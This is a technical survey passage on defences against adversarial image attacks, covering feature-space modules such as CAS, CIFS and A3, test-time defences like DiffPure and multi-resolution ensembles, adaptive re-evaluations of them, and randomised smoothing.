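By 2021, most designers of feature-space defences were adding to adversarial training rather than trying to replace it. They trained a network on PGD images in the usual way, inserted a small module between its layers, and hoped to gain a few more points of robust accuracy. Their papers usually compare the same network with and without the module, which earlier work often failed to do. The standard test case was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

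### Suppressing channels

A convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, each of which records one feature at every position in the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared the 512 channels at the end of ResNet-18 on clean and attacked images. In a normally trained network, attacked images made the channels more active overall and spread the activity more evenly, including over channels that clean images of the same class rarely used. Adversarial training corrected the higher activity but did not fully correct the spread, and about 150 rarely used channels still became active under attack.

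Their module, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), tries to turn these channels down. It averages each channel over the image and passes the averages to an auxiliary classifier with one linear layer. The weight $M_{k,c}$ in that layer measures how much channel $k$ counts towards class $c$, and the module multiplies the channel by it:

$$\tilde z_k = M_{k,c}\, z_k.$$

During training, $c$ is the correct class. At inference the correct class is unknown, so the module uses the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts. An attacker who fools the auxiliary classifier therefore makes the module favour the channels of a wrong class.

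Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested this with an attack that raises a mixture of two losses,

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,L_{\text{out}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ comes from the network's output and $L_{\text{aux}}$ from the auxiliary classifiers. Bai and colleagues had attacked CAS with the same $\beta$ that they used in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose it. With $\beta = 0$, so that the attack considered only the output, CAS scored 88.2% under 100 steps of PGD, which is higher than its 86.7% on clean images. An attack that raises accuracy is broken. The likely reason is that the module's choice of class is all or nothing, so the output's gradient doesn't show how to change it. When the attack concentrated on the first of the two CAS modules, accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 44.7% for the same network without CAS.

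Yan and colleagues' own module, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), also uses an auxiliary classifier $A$, but measures how much each channel matters to its two highest-scoring classes. The relevance $g_k$ of channel $k$ is the rate at which the sum of those two logits rises when the whole channel rises. A softmax then turns the relevances into multipliers:

$$g_k = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 2}} A(z+\delta)_i\,\Big|_{\delta=0}, \qquad \tilde z_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}\, z_k.$$

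For three channels with relevances of 2, 0 and −1, the multipliers are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Relevances computed from the rest of the network could be more accurate than those from an auxiliary classifier, but the forward pass would then include a gradient that training would have to differentiate. With several modules, the order of the derivatives would rise with each one.

With two classes, the module can recover from a mistake. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.6% of images under 20 steps of PGD, but first or second for 71.7%. When CIFS used only the top class, every attack that fooled the auxiliary classifier also made the output wrong. When it used two, an attack on the auxiliary classifiers left them with 48.7% accuracy, while the output was 55.0% accurate.

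The measured benefit depends heavily on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks overfit: their robust accuracy peaks soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, then declines as the network goes on fitting the training images. These are the scores under 100 steps of PGD:

| Network | Last epoch, plain | Last epoch, CIFS | Best epoch, plain | Best epoch, CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
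| ResNet-18 | 44.7% | 48.7% | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 47.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% | 52.0% |

CIFS gained about 4 points over the plain network at the end of training, but the best version of the plain network saved during training matched CIFS on ResNet-18 and beat it by 2 points on the larger network. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the reduced overfitting and suggest that CIFS lowers the network's capacity. Adding CIFS to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a different loss, reduced accuracy from 48.8% to 43.7%.

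### From suppression to rescaling

CAS and CIFS treat some channels as harmful and suppress them. In 2023, Kim and colleagues objected that features an attacker can exploit may still contain useful information, which is consistent with the theory of non-robust features. Their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), uses a learned mask to split the features into a robust and a non-robust part, then passes the non-robust part through extra layers trained to recover its useful information.

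Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, doubted that these extra layers were easy to interpret, since they look much like the rest of the network. Their module, A3, has one small matrix of learned weights and otherwise follows a fixed formula. It adds 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, while FSR adds 1.26 million.

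A3 works in three steps, normally after the last block of layers:

1. A linear layer turns the channel averages into one number $u_k$ per channel, and a sigmoid turns that into a mask value $m_k$ close to 0 or 1.
2. The module adds up the absolute activations of all channels, $s_1$, and of the selected channels alone, $s_2$, and computes $f = \ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. It rescales each channel by an amount that depends on $f$ and on whether the mask selected the channel.

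The rescaling has two modes that differ only in a sign:

$$r_k = f\,m_k + (1-f)(1-m_k), \qquad z_k^{\text{att}} = z_k\,(1-r_k), \qquad z_k^{\text{amp}} = z_k\,(1+r_k).$$

If the activations add up to 1,000 and the selected channels contribute 100, $f$ is 0.67. Attenuation multiplies the selected channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67, while amplification multiplies them by 1.67 and 1.33. Both modes rescale every channel, but the change in balance between channels is what can change the label. Relative to the other channels, attenuation halves the selected ones and amplification raises them by a quarter.

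The network uses attenuation at inference. Amplification serves only as a bad example during training, through two losses that the developer adds to ordinary adversarial training. The first is a ranking loss,

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(L(x'_{\text{att}},y) - L(x_{\text{amp}},y),\,0\big),$$

where $x'_{\text{att}}$ stands for the attacked image processed with attenuation and $x_{\text{amp}}$ for the clean image processed with amplification. The penalty disappears once the network does at least as well on the first as on the second. If the two losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the penalty is 0.5, and the network can remove it by improving on the attacked image or by getting worse in amplification mode.

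The second is a contrastive loss on the logits:

$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(Z'_{\text{att}},\,Z_{\text{att}})/10}}{e^{\cos(Z'_{\text{att}},\,Z_{\text{att}})/10}+e^{\cos(Z'_{\text{att}},\,Z_{\text{amp}})/10}}.$$

It pulls the attacked image's logits $Z'_{\text{att}}$ towards the clean image's logits in attenuation mode and pushes them away in amplification mode. It is related to adversarial logit pairing but improves on it by using the cosine, which depends only on direction, so the network can't reduce the loss by making all its logits small.

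Gonçalves and colleagues retrained several earlier methods for comparison, including RiFT, which fine-tunes the weights of an adversarially trained network and has no feature module.

| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| with CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| with CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
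| with FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| with RiFT | 85.57% | 50.79% | 46.21% |
| with A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS score higher than the plain network under PGD but lower under AutoAttack. Yan and colleagues reported an AutoAttack gain of 2.2 points for CIFS, but they ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, on 2,000 images. RiFT scores higher than FSR without modifying the features directly. A3 scores highest in both columns, but its lead over the plain network is 9.5 points under PGD and only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

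### A3 with the module switched off

One experiment in the A3 paper comes close to separating the effect of the module from the effect of the weights. Gonçalves and colleagues took a network trained with A3 and replaced the module with a step that leaves its input unchanged. They also tried the module in amplification mode, trained a version with a hard mask whose values are exactly 0 or 1, and trained another with the module after the first block instead of the last.

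| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| A3, amplification mode at inference | 50.38% | 45.92% |
| A3, switched off at inference | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| A3 with a hard mask | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| A3 after the first block | 52.12% | 47.02% |
| A3 as published | 58.66% | 47.28% |

With its module switched off, the network trained with A3 still scores 2.4 points higher than the plain network under AutoAttack. Switching the module on adds another 0.6 points. Even in amplification mode, which is meant to do harm, the A3 network scores 1.6 points higher than the plain one. This suggests, though Gonçalves and colleagues don't say so, that about four fifths of A3's gain comes from the weights learned in training, and that rescaling features at inference contributes little.

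The module may still help during training by pushing the earlier layers to learn better features. A3 would then still be a feature-space defence, but one that acts mostly before the network is used. Or the two extra losses may have helped on their own, because they bring clean images and a form of logit pairing into training. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 45.4% without the ranking loss and 46.7% without the contrastive loss, but the module is present in both tests. Reduced overfitting, as with CIFS, is a third possibility. The missing experiment is a plain ResNet-18 with a comparable contrastive loss and no rescaling, tested at its best epoch.

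The remaining 0.6 points amount to 56 of the 10,000 test images. Small changes in testing can shift scores by about as much. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

In the PGD column, by contrast, the active module accounts for 7.1 points of the 9.5-point gain. The three variants in the middle of the table show almost none of this extra gain, though they do nearly as well as the published version under AutoAttack, so it probably isn't real robustness. Changing the attack's loss also affects accuracy more than it should. With A3, 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss leave 57.0% accuracy, but 30 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss leave 52.3%. On the plain network, the two results are within a point of each other.

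The mask may be part of the explanation. Gonçalves and colleagues chose a smooth mask because the abrupt selection of activations in k-Winners-Take-All had hidden that network's gradients. But their formula simplifies to

$$m_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_k+\text{noise})/0.1}},$$

and the division by 0.1 makes the curve very steep in the middle and nearly flat elsewhere. Its slope is 2.5 when $u_k$ plus the noise is 0, and 0.0005 when it is 1. The mask has a gradient everywhere, but for most channels an attacker will learn very little from it. If the developer leaves the random noise on at inference, the attacker also has to average over it.

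Gonçalves and colleagues checked for hidden gradients. Accuracy fell as they raised PGD from 1 to 200 steps and the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and AutoAttack's one black-box attack was weaker than its three white-box ones. These results show none of the general warning signs from 2018 that they checked for, which is some evidence against hidden gradients. But they report no attack designed against A3. A simple one would compute adversarial images with the module switched off, or with a less steep mask, and then submit them to the complete network. Yan and colleagues' attack on CAS, which targeted the module instead of the output, shows how much adapting an attack to the defence can matter.

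Compared with other networks and training methods, A3 improved accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Placing modules after each of the last two blocks of ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to 36.9%, well below the plain network, so the method is sensitive to its settings.

### DeepDefense

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, went the other way and left out adversarial training. They train on clean images and add a penalty that aligns the features $F_i$ of each chosen layer with the gradient of the loss at that layer:

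$$L + \sum_i \beta_i\left(1-\frac{\langle \nabla_{F_i}L,\;F_i\rangle}{\|\nabla_{F_i}L\|\,\|F_i\|}\right).$$

The argument is easiest to follow for the input image. If the gradient points in exactly the same direction as the image $x$, changes at right angles to $x$ have, to a first approximation, no effect on the loss. Only changes along $x$ affect it, and these mostly make the picture brighter or darker, which Lin and colleagues consider harmless.

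This reasoning has several gaps. The approximation holds only for very small changes, and the penalty controls the gradient's direction but not its length. The alignment also carries over poorly to new images, with an average cosine of about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images in the first layer. At a cosine of 0.54, the part of the gradient at right angles to the features has 84% of the gradient's full length. Training a network to point its gradient in an unhelpful direction could also cause gradient masking.

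The tests on CIFAR-10 fit that suspicion. Each score is the share of images that a small network still classified correctly, counting only images that all the compared networks got right before the attack:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
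| "AutoAttack" | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The last row can't be right. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, yet the undefended network reportedly keeps 86.3% accuracy against the whole set and 0.0% against targeted APGD alone, so something in that run must have failed. Lin and colleagues don't state the attack budgets behind the table, which makes comparing rows risky. Within the targeted APGD row, where all networks faced the same attack, DeepDefense scores almost 9 points lower than adversarial training. Their claim that it outperforms adversarial training depends on results against the weaker attacks.

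### Gains from the loss, the weights and the data

Modules like A3 compete with changes to training that leave the architecture alone. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains on clean images and adds a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

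Here $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how far one such list is from another. TRADES is close to logit pairing, but its training attack maximises the change in prediction, which is the same quantity the penalty reduces. In the comparison by Gonçalves and colleagues, switching ResNet-18 from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES raised its AutoAttack score from 44.3% to 47.0%. That gain is almost as large as the one from A3, and TRADES adds nothing to the network. The two gains partly add up, since A3 with TRADES reached 49.3%.

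Adversarial weight perturbation, by Wu and colleagues in 2020, extends the attack to the network's own parameters. At each training step it looks for a small change $v$ to the weights that makes the loss on attacked images as large as possible, and then trains against that as well:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The limit on $v$ is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, so scaling up the weights doesn't weaken the perturbation, whereas it does weaken a feature perturbation of fixed size. Bai and colleagues describe the method as regularising the loss landscape over the weights. It favours solutions where the loss changes slowly as the weights change, and these tend to overfit less.

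Larger networks also improve robustness. With ordinary adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 scored 48.2% under AutoAttack, 3.9 points more than ResNet-18 and about a point more than ResNet-18 with A3. However, it needs twelve times as much computation per image as ResNet-18, whereas A3 adds 0.4%. For someone who has to use a small network, a module that adds little computation could be a sensible choice even if its benefit is mostly in the weights.

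The biggest gains have come from training larger networks on far more images, most of them produced by a generative model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained WideResNets of different sizes on large synthetic versions of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose with the size of both the network and the dataset. Better synthetic images gave more robustness for the same computation, and poor ones limited the gains from further scaling.

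Bartoldson and colleagues also found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some images perturbed within the 8/255 budget no longer clearly show their original class. People misclassify these images too, so a perfect score at this budget is the wrong target.

Scaling may work differently against attackers without a pixel budget. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks, most without adversarial training, on images with geometric masks, altered styles and other visible changes. A tenfold increase in training images lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in network size lowered it by 13.4 points. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these estimates don't fully separate the two effects.

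### Leading scores and their cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* covers RobustBench networks published up to 2024. Its highest CIFAR-10 score under AutoAttack is 75.28% at 8/255, achieved by a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues. On ImageNet, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse leads with 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' own WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10.

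One of the two CIFAR-10 entries builds on the other. MeanSparse, a feature-space method, takes a network that has already been adversarially trained and replaces features close to their average value with the average itself, so that small disturbances have no effect. Amini and colleagues applied it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which had scored 73.71%, and gained 1.6 points to set the current record. The original 73.7 points came from a very large network, synthetic data and adversarial training. Like reducing an image's colour depth, replacing features with their average removes some of the gradient, so the 1.6-point gain depends on how well AutoAttack handles this.

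Robust networks still make more mistakes on ordinary images. The ResNet-18 in A3's comparison classified 85.0% of clean images correctly after adversarial training, while *VanillaBench* gives 93.0% for an ordinarily trained one. A3 cost a further 0.7 points, and CIFS 4.4. *VanillaBench* measures this loss for 186 robust networks, 166 of them in the three groups with an $L_\infty$ budget:

| Dataset and budget | Average loss against a similar ordinary network | Average loss against the best ordinary network | The same for the ten most robust networks |
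|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 12.0 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 29.5 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points | 13.1 points |

The first column is the best estimate of the clean accuracy lost to robust training itself, because the other columns also reflect better architectures and, in some cases, more data. The estimate is inexact because nobody had published the clean accuracy of the same architecture for about half of the networks, so *VanillaBench* substitutes a related one. On CIFAR-100, including only exact matches lowers the average loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

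The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks lose less clean accuracy than the average robust network, so more robustness hasn't always meant lower clean accuracy. Bigger networks and more data improve both. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, loses the least clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, scoring 4.3 points below the best ordinary network.

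## 2022–2026: Defences at test time and certified features

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, so some groups have looked for robustness at test time, when the network classifies an image. Their defences clean the image first, or run the network on several noisy or shifted copies and combine the results. Both approaches add randomness or long computations, which had already hidden the gradients of several defences by 2018.

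### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, from 2022, cleans each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. It first adds noise to the image $x$, which an attacker may have changed:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the share of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown out the attacker's much smaller change, so that the model rebuilds a natural picture without it. The noise must be strong enough to do this without destroying the original content. Like PixelDefend, DiffPure works only on the image, so it is an input-space defence. Its designers claimed better robustness than adversarial training.

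A proper attack on DiffPure must compute a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory and is easy to get wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises the later re-evaluations. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests of diffusion purification had used flawed gradients and purified each image only once. After they corrected both faults, the robustness collapsed, even in versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote. A separate test framework, DiffHammer, confirmed this. Talluri's summary supports the finding that robustness fell, but it gives no corrected accuracies to show by how much.

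Testing a random purification defence only once per image overstates its robustness. If an attacked image gets a wrong label in 30% of purifications, it will pass a single trial 70% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%. Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws.

### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined random changes to the image with predictions from hidden layers. They claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. These figures matched those of the top three networks on CIFAR-10 and beat the best on CIFAR-100 by about 5 points. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%.

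The network is a ResNet-152 that its developers first trained on ImageNet. It receives four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all enlarged back to 32 pixels and stacked into a single input with 12 channels instead of 3. In simplified form, the copy at resolution $r$ is

$$x_r = \mathrm{up}\big(\mathrm{down}_r(x)+\xi_1\big)+\xi_2,$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are random noise of strength 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The defence also shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

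Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a linear classifier on each of several hidden layers, as LAFEAT had done to attack networks. They used these classifiers for defence because they had noticed that an attack can change the final label from "dog" to "car" while most hidden layers still respond as they would to a dog. However, they observed this in attacks on the final output, and an attacker who knows about the hidden classifiers can target them too.

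The defence then has to merge the layers' predictions. If it simply averaged them, an attacker could win by producing one enormous logit in one layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this, inspired by Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. CrossMax works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the largest logit from all the logits, so that the layer's top class scores 0.
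2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, keep only the $k$-th highest score across the layers. The released code uses $k=3$.

In this invented example, an attacker controls layer 4 and has made it strongly favour "truck". Each cell shows the logit, then its values after steps 1 and 2.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 → 0 → 0 | 3 → −1 → 0 | 1 → −3 → −3 |
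| Layer 2 | 5 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −3 → −2 | 1 → −4 → −4 |
| Layer 3 | 6 → 0 → 0 | 3 → −3 → −2 | 1 → −5 → −5 |
| Layer 4 | 2 → −18 → −18 | 1 → −19 → −18 | 20 → 0 → 0 |
| Average of the original logits | 4.25 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| CrossMax (third-highest) | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Averaging gives "truck", while CrossMax gives "cat". To change the result, the attacker has to raise "truck" in several layers at once.

But the gradient doesn't show how to do that. The final truck score of −4 comes from layer 2 alone, so its gradient contains no information about the truck logits in the other layers. As soon as the attacker raises layer 2's score above −3, layer 1 supplies the third-highest score and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this switching as an advantage, because it keeps changing the gradient the attacker has to follow. k-Winners-Take-All had also relied on abrupt changes in which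 activations counted, and an attack that averaged over those changes broke it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks, each easy to fool, and tested them with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. At a perturbation size of 6/255 on CIFAR-10, combining the networks' scores with CrossMax gave 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging. CrossMax may have made the ensemble more robust, but the result should have raised suspicion because a failed gradient attack explains it at least as well.

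Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had evidence for their defence that most earlier defences lacked. When they optimised an image to make their classifier give it a chosen label, the result looked to people like the chosen class. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way too, while attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. The resemblance seemed to show that the classifier's gradients were informative and that it relied on the same patterns people do.

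### What was left after adaptive attacks

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original tests of the defence were reliable. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. When they held the random choices fixed, the surface became much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. They also ran the unit test of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which an attack has to find adversarial examples known to exist. The original attack passed on 60% of images, far below the 95% the test's designers require.

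They trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset with perturbations of up to 8/255, averaging ten runs to account for randomness. The starting accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10. The published figure of 72% was higher because it came from larger models and longer training that the designers hadn't released.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
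|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a Carlini-Wagner loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

PGD with 500 steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because many steps compensate for some of the noise. The largest single drop, 21 points on CIFAR-10, came from bypassing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, computed adversarial images on that version, and tested them on the full defence. These images worked better than images made on the full defence itself, which suggests that CrossMax was masking gradients rather than adding real robustness.

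Averaging gradients over the random changes lowered accuracy by another 5 points. Using more PGD steps, up to 100 random draws per gradient and a better loss lowered it by 16 more. A separate attack based on APGD started with three times the permitted perturbation budget and reduced it to the limit during the run, which helps the search find promising directions. This attack alone reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, and together with the PGD attack it reduced accuracy to 10.9%.

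With 100 images, the sampling error is about 3 points at an accuracy of 11%, so the small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, but the fall from 61.8% is much larger than that error. The remaining accuracy is higher than the 0% typical of undefended networks, so the defence may provide some real robustness, but Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.0% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training. The version of the defence that added adversarial training was not tested because its designers had not released it.

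These results also weaken the argument from interpretable images. Robust networks tend to have interpretable gradients, but a network can have such gradients without being robust. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, had already shown interpretable changes together with low robustness. An optimiser that can change an image without limit can follow the broad slope of the loss until a recognisable cat appears. Within 8/255 it has to get past the spikes, so its success without a limit is little evidence of whether it will succeed within one.

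### The bug in the first evaluation

An earlier version of the evaluation, from November 2024, had reported accuracy near zero. Its attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes finding the mistake after he couldn't reproduce the attack with his own code. He examined the attackers' code and found that the change to the image grew from 8/255 after one round to 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One published example had reached 83/255, about ten times the limit, and 20 rounds could in theory reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image flat grey.

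The attackers acknowledged the error within two days and corrected the paper. Their new attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the defence. This check takes little effort and is as necessary for tests that report near-zero accuracy as for those that report high accuracy.

Fort also ran his own attack, correctly limited to 8/255, on a stronger model that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. The corrected 13.6% is for a smaller released model, so the two results are compatible. Both are far below the claimed 48%.

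He also suggested that the network's answers to some successful attacks on the defence weren't mistakes. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images within the 8/255 limit and a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly chose the same classes as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Two low-resolution images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, but they fit the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues that ambiguous images help to keep robust accuracy at this budget below about 90%. Such images can't explain why a defence has a robust accuracy of only 11%. Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of the changes in their own adversarial images were interpretable, such as one from "cat" to "dog".

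### Stochastic resonance

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, proposed a defence that needs no training at all. It shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, computes the features of each shifted copy, shifts the feature maps back into line, and averages them:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\big(g(s_i(x))\big).$$

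Here $s_i$ shifts the image and $A_i$ undoes the shift in the features. Shifts of up to $d$ pixels in each direction give $(2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 for $d=3$. Stochastic resonance is an older technique that recovers fine detail from a coarsely measured signal by adding small disturbances, measuring the signal again each time and averaging the results.

A feature map usually has fewer positions than the image has pixels, so even a one-pixel shift changes which pixels contribute to each position. An adversarial change that fits the original grid should therefore affect the features of each shifted copy differently. If those effects are uncorrelated, averaging $N$ copies reduces their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt N$, which is 7 for 49 copies. Shifting the features back before averaging should preserve the real content, whereas blurring would lose some of it.

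However, the effects may not be uncorrelated, because an attacker who knows about the shifts can look for a change whose effects add up across all the copies. Such an attacker can also compute the exact gradient of the whole defence, because the set of shifts is fixed and every step is differentiable.

Lao and colleagues ran this attack themselves on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, giving the attacker every shifted copy and its gradient. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

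| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With resonance, attacker ignores it | With resonance, attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 47.4% | 55.5% | 52.7% |
| Combination of attacks | 45.9% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | no figure |

The defence gains 5 to 6 points over adversarial training against an attacker who knows about it, and 8 to 9 points against one who doesn't. Clean accuracy barely changes, falling from 85.0% to 84.9%. The smaller gain is more credible than those of many earlier defences because nothing in the method obviously blocks the gradient. But adversarial training accounts for 45.9 of the 51.0 points in the third row, and the 49.8% under AutoAttack was measured on images made without taking the shifts into account.

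The gain also does not clearly depend on working in feature space. For CIFAR-10, Lao and colleagues averaged the features of the shifted images just before the final layer. Because that layer is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the images' logits. Averaging in earlier layers is not equivalent to averaging logits, and on ImageNet they found that running only the first block of a ResNet-50 on the shifted copies was enough to improve robustness substantially.

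The reported improvements are larger for networks without adversarial training. An MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions, went from 0.03% to 65.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. This is higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy against an attacker who knew the defence. Unless the attack on the MLP-Mixer also accounted for every shift, the result mainly shows that PGD images depend on exact pixel alignment.

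Lao and colleagues count the time and memory that an adaptive attack needs as part of the protection. With 100 steps of PGD, the attack took eight times as long as usual. Attacking one 224 by 224 pixel image on a ResNet-50 required 10.6 GB of memory instead of 346 MB, which they call impractical on standard hardware. But an attacker can avoid most of the extra memory by first computing the average features, then running backpropagation through one shifted copy at a time and adding up the gradients. This gives the same gradient but takes longer, so these requirements are no real barrier to an attacker who is willing to wait.

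### Randomised smoothing

All these defences could claim robustness only because attacks on them had failed. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established in 2019, gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the underlying classifier gives a noisy copy the label $c$, the smoothed classifier returns

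$$\hat f(x)=\arg\max_c\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x)=\Pr\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big].$$

A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so these probabilities can't change abruptly. For any classifier, a change $\delta$ to the image moves $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, because moving straight across such a boundary shifts as much of the cloud as possible to the other side.

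The label $y$ is safe as long as $p_y$ stays above one half, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is zero. It therefore can't change if

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(p_y(x)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, an image that keeps its label in 90% of noisy copies is safe against every change of length up to 0.64, and one that keeps it in 99% is safe up to 1.16. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether anyone can compute a useful gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

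The radii are small compared with the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 has length 1.74, and certifying against it with $\sigma=0.5$ would require the classifier to give the same label to more than 99.97% of noisy copies. More noise increases the radius for a given probability but makes images harder to recognise, so developers usually train the underlying classifier on noisy images. They also have to estimate the probability by running the network many times, often 1,000 or more for each image.

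### Feature-Space Smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a class label, but many newer systems that process images produce text instead. In January 2026, Xia, Ding and colleagues applied smoothing to these systems' image encoder, which turns a picture into features (*Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*). Smoothing only the encoder takes much less computation than running the whole system on every noisy copy of the image.

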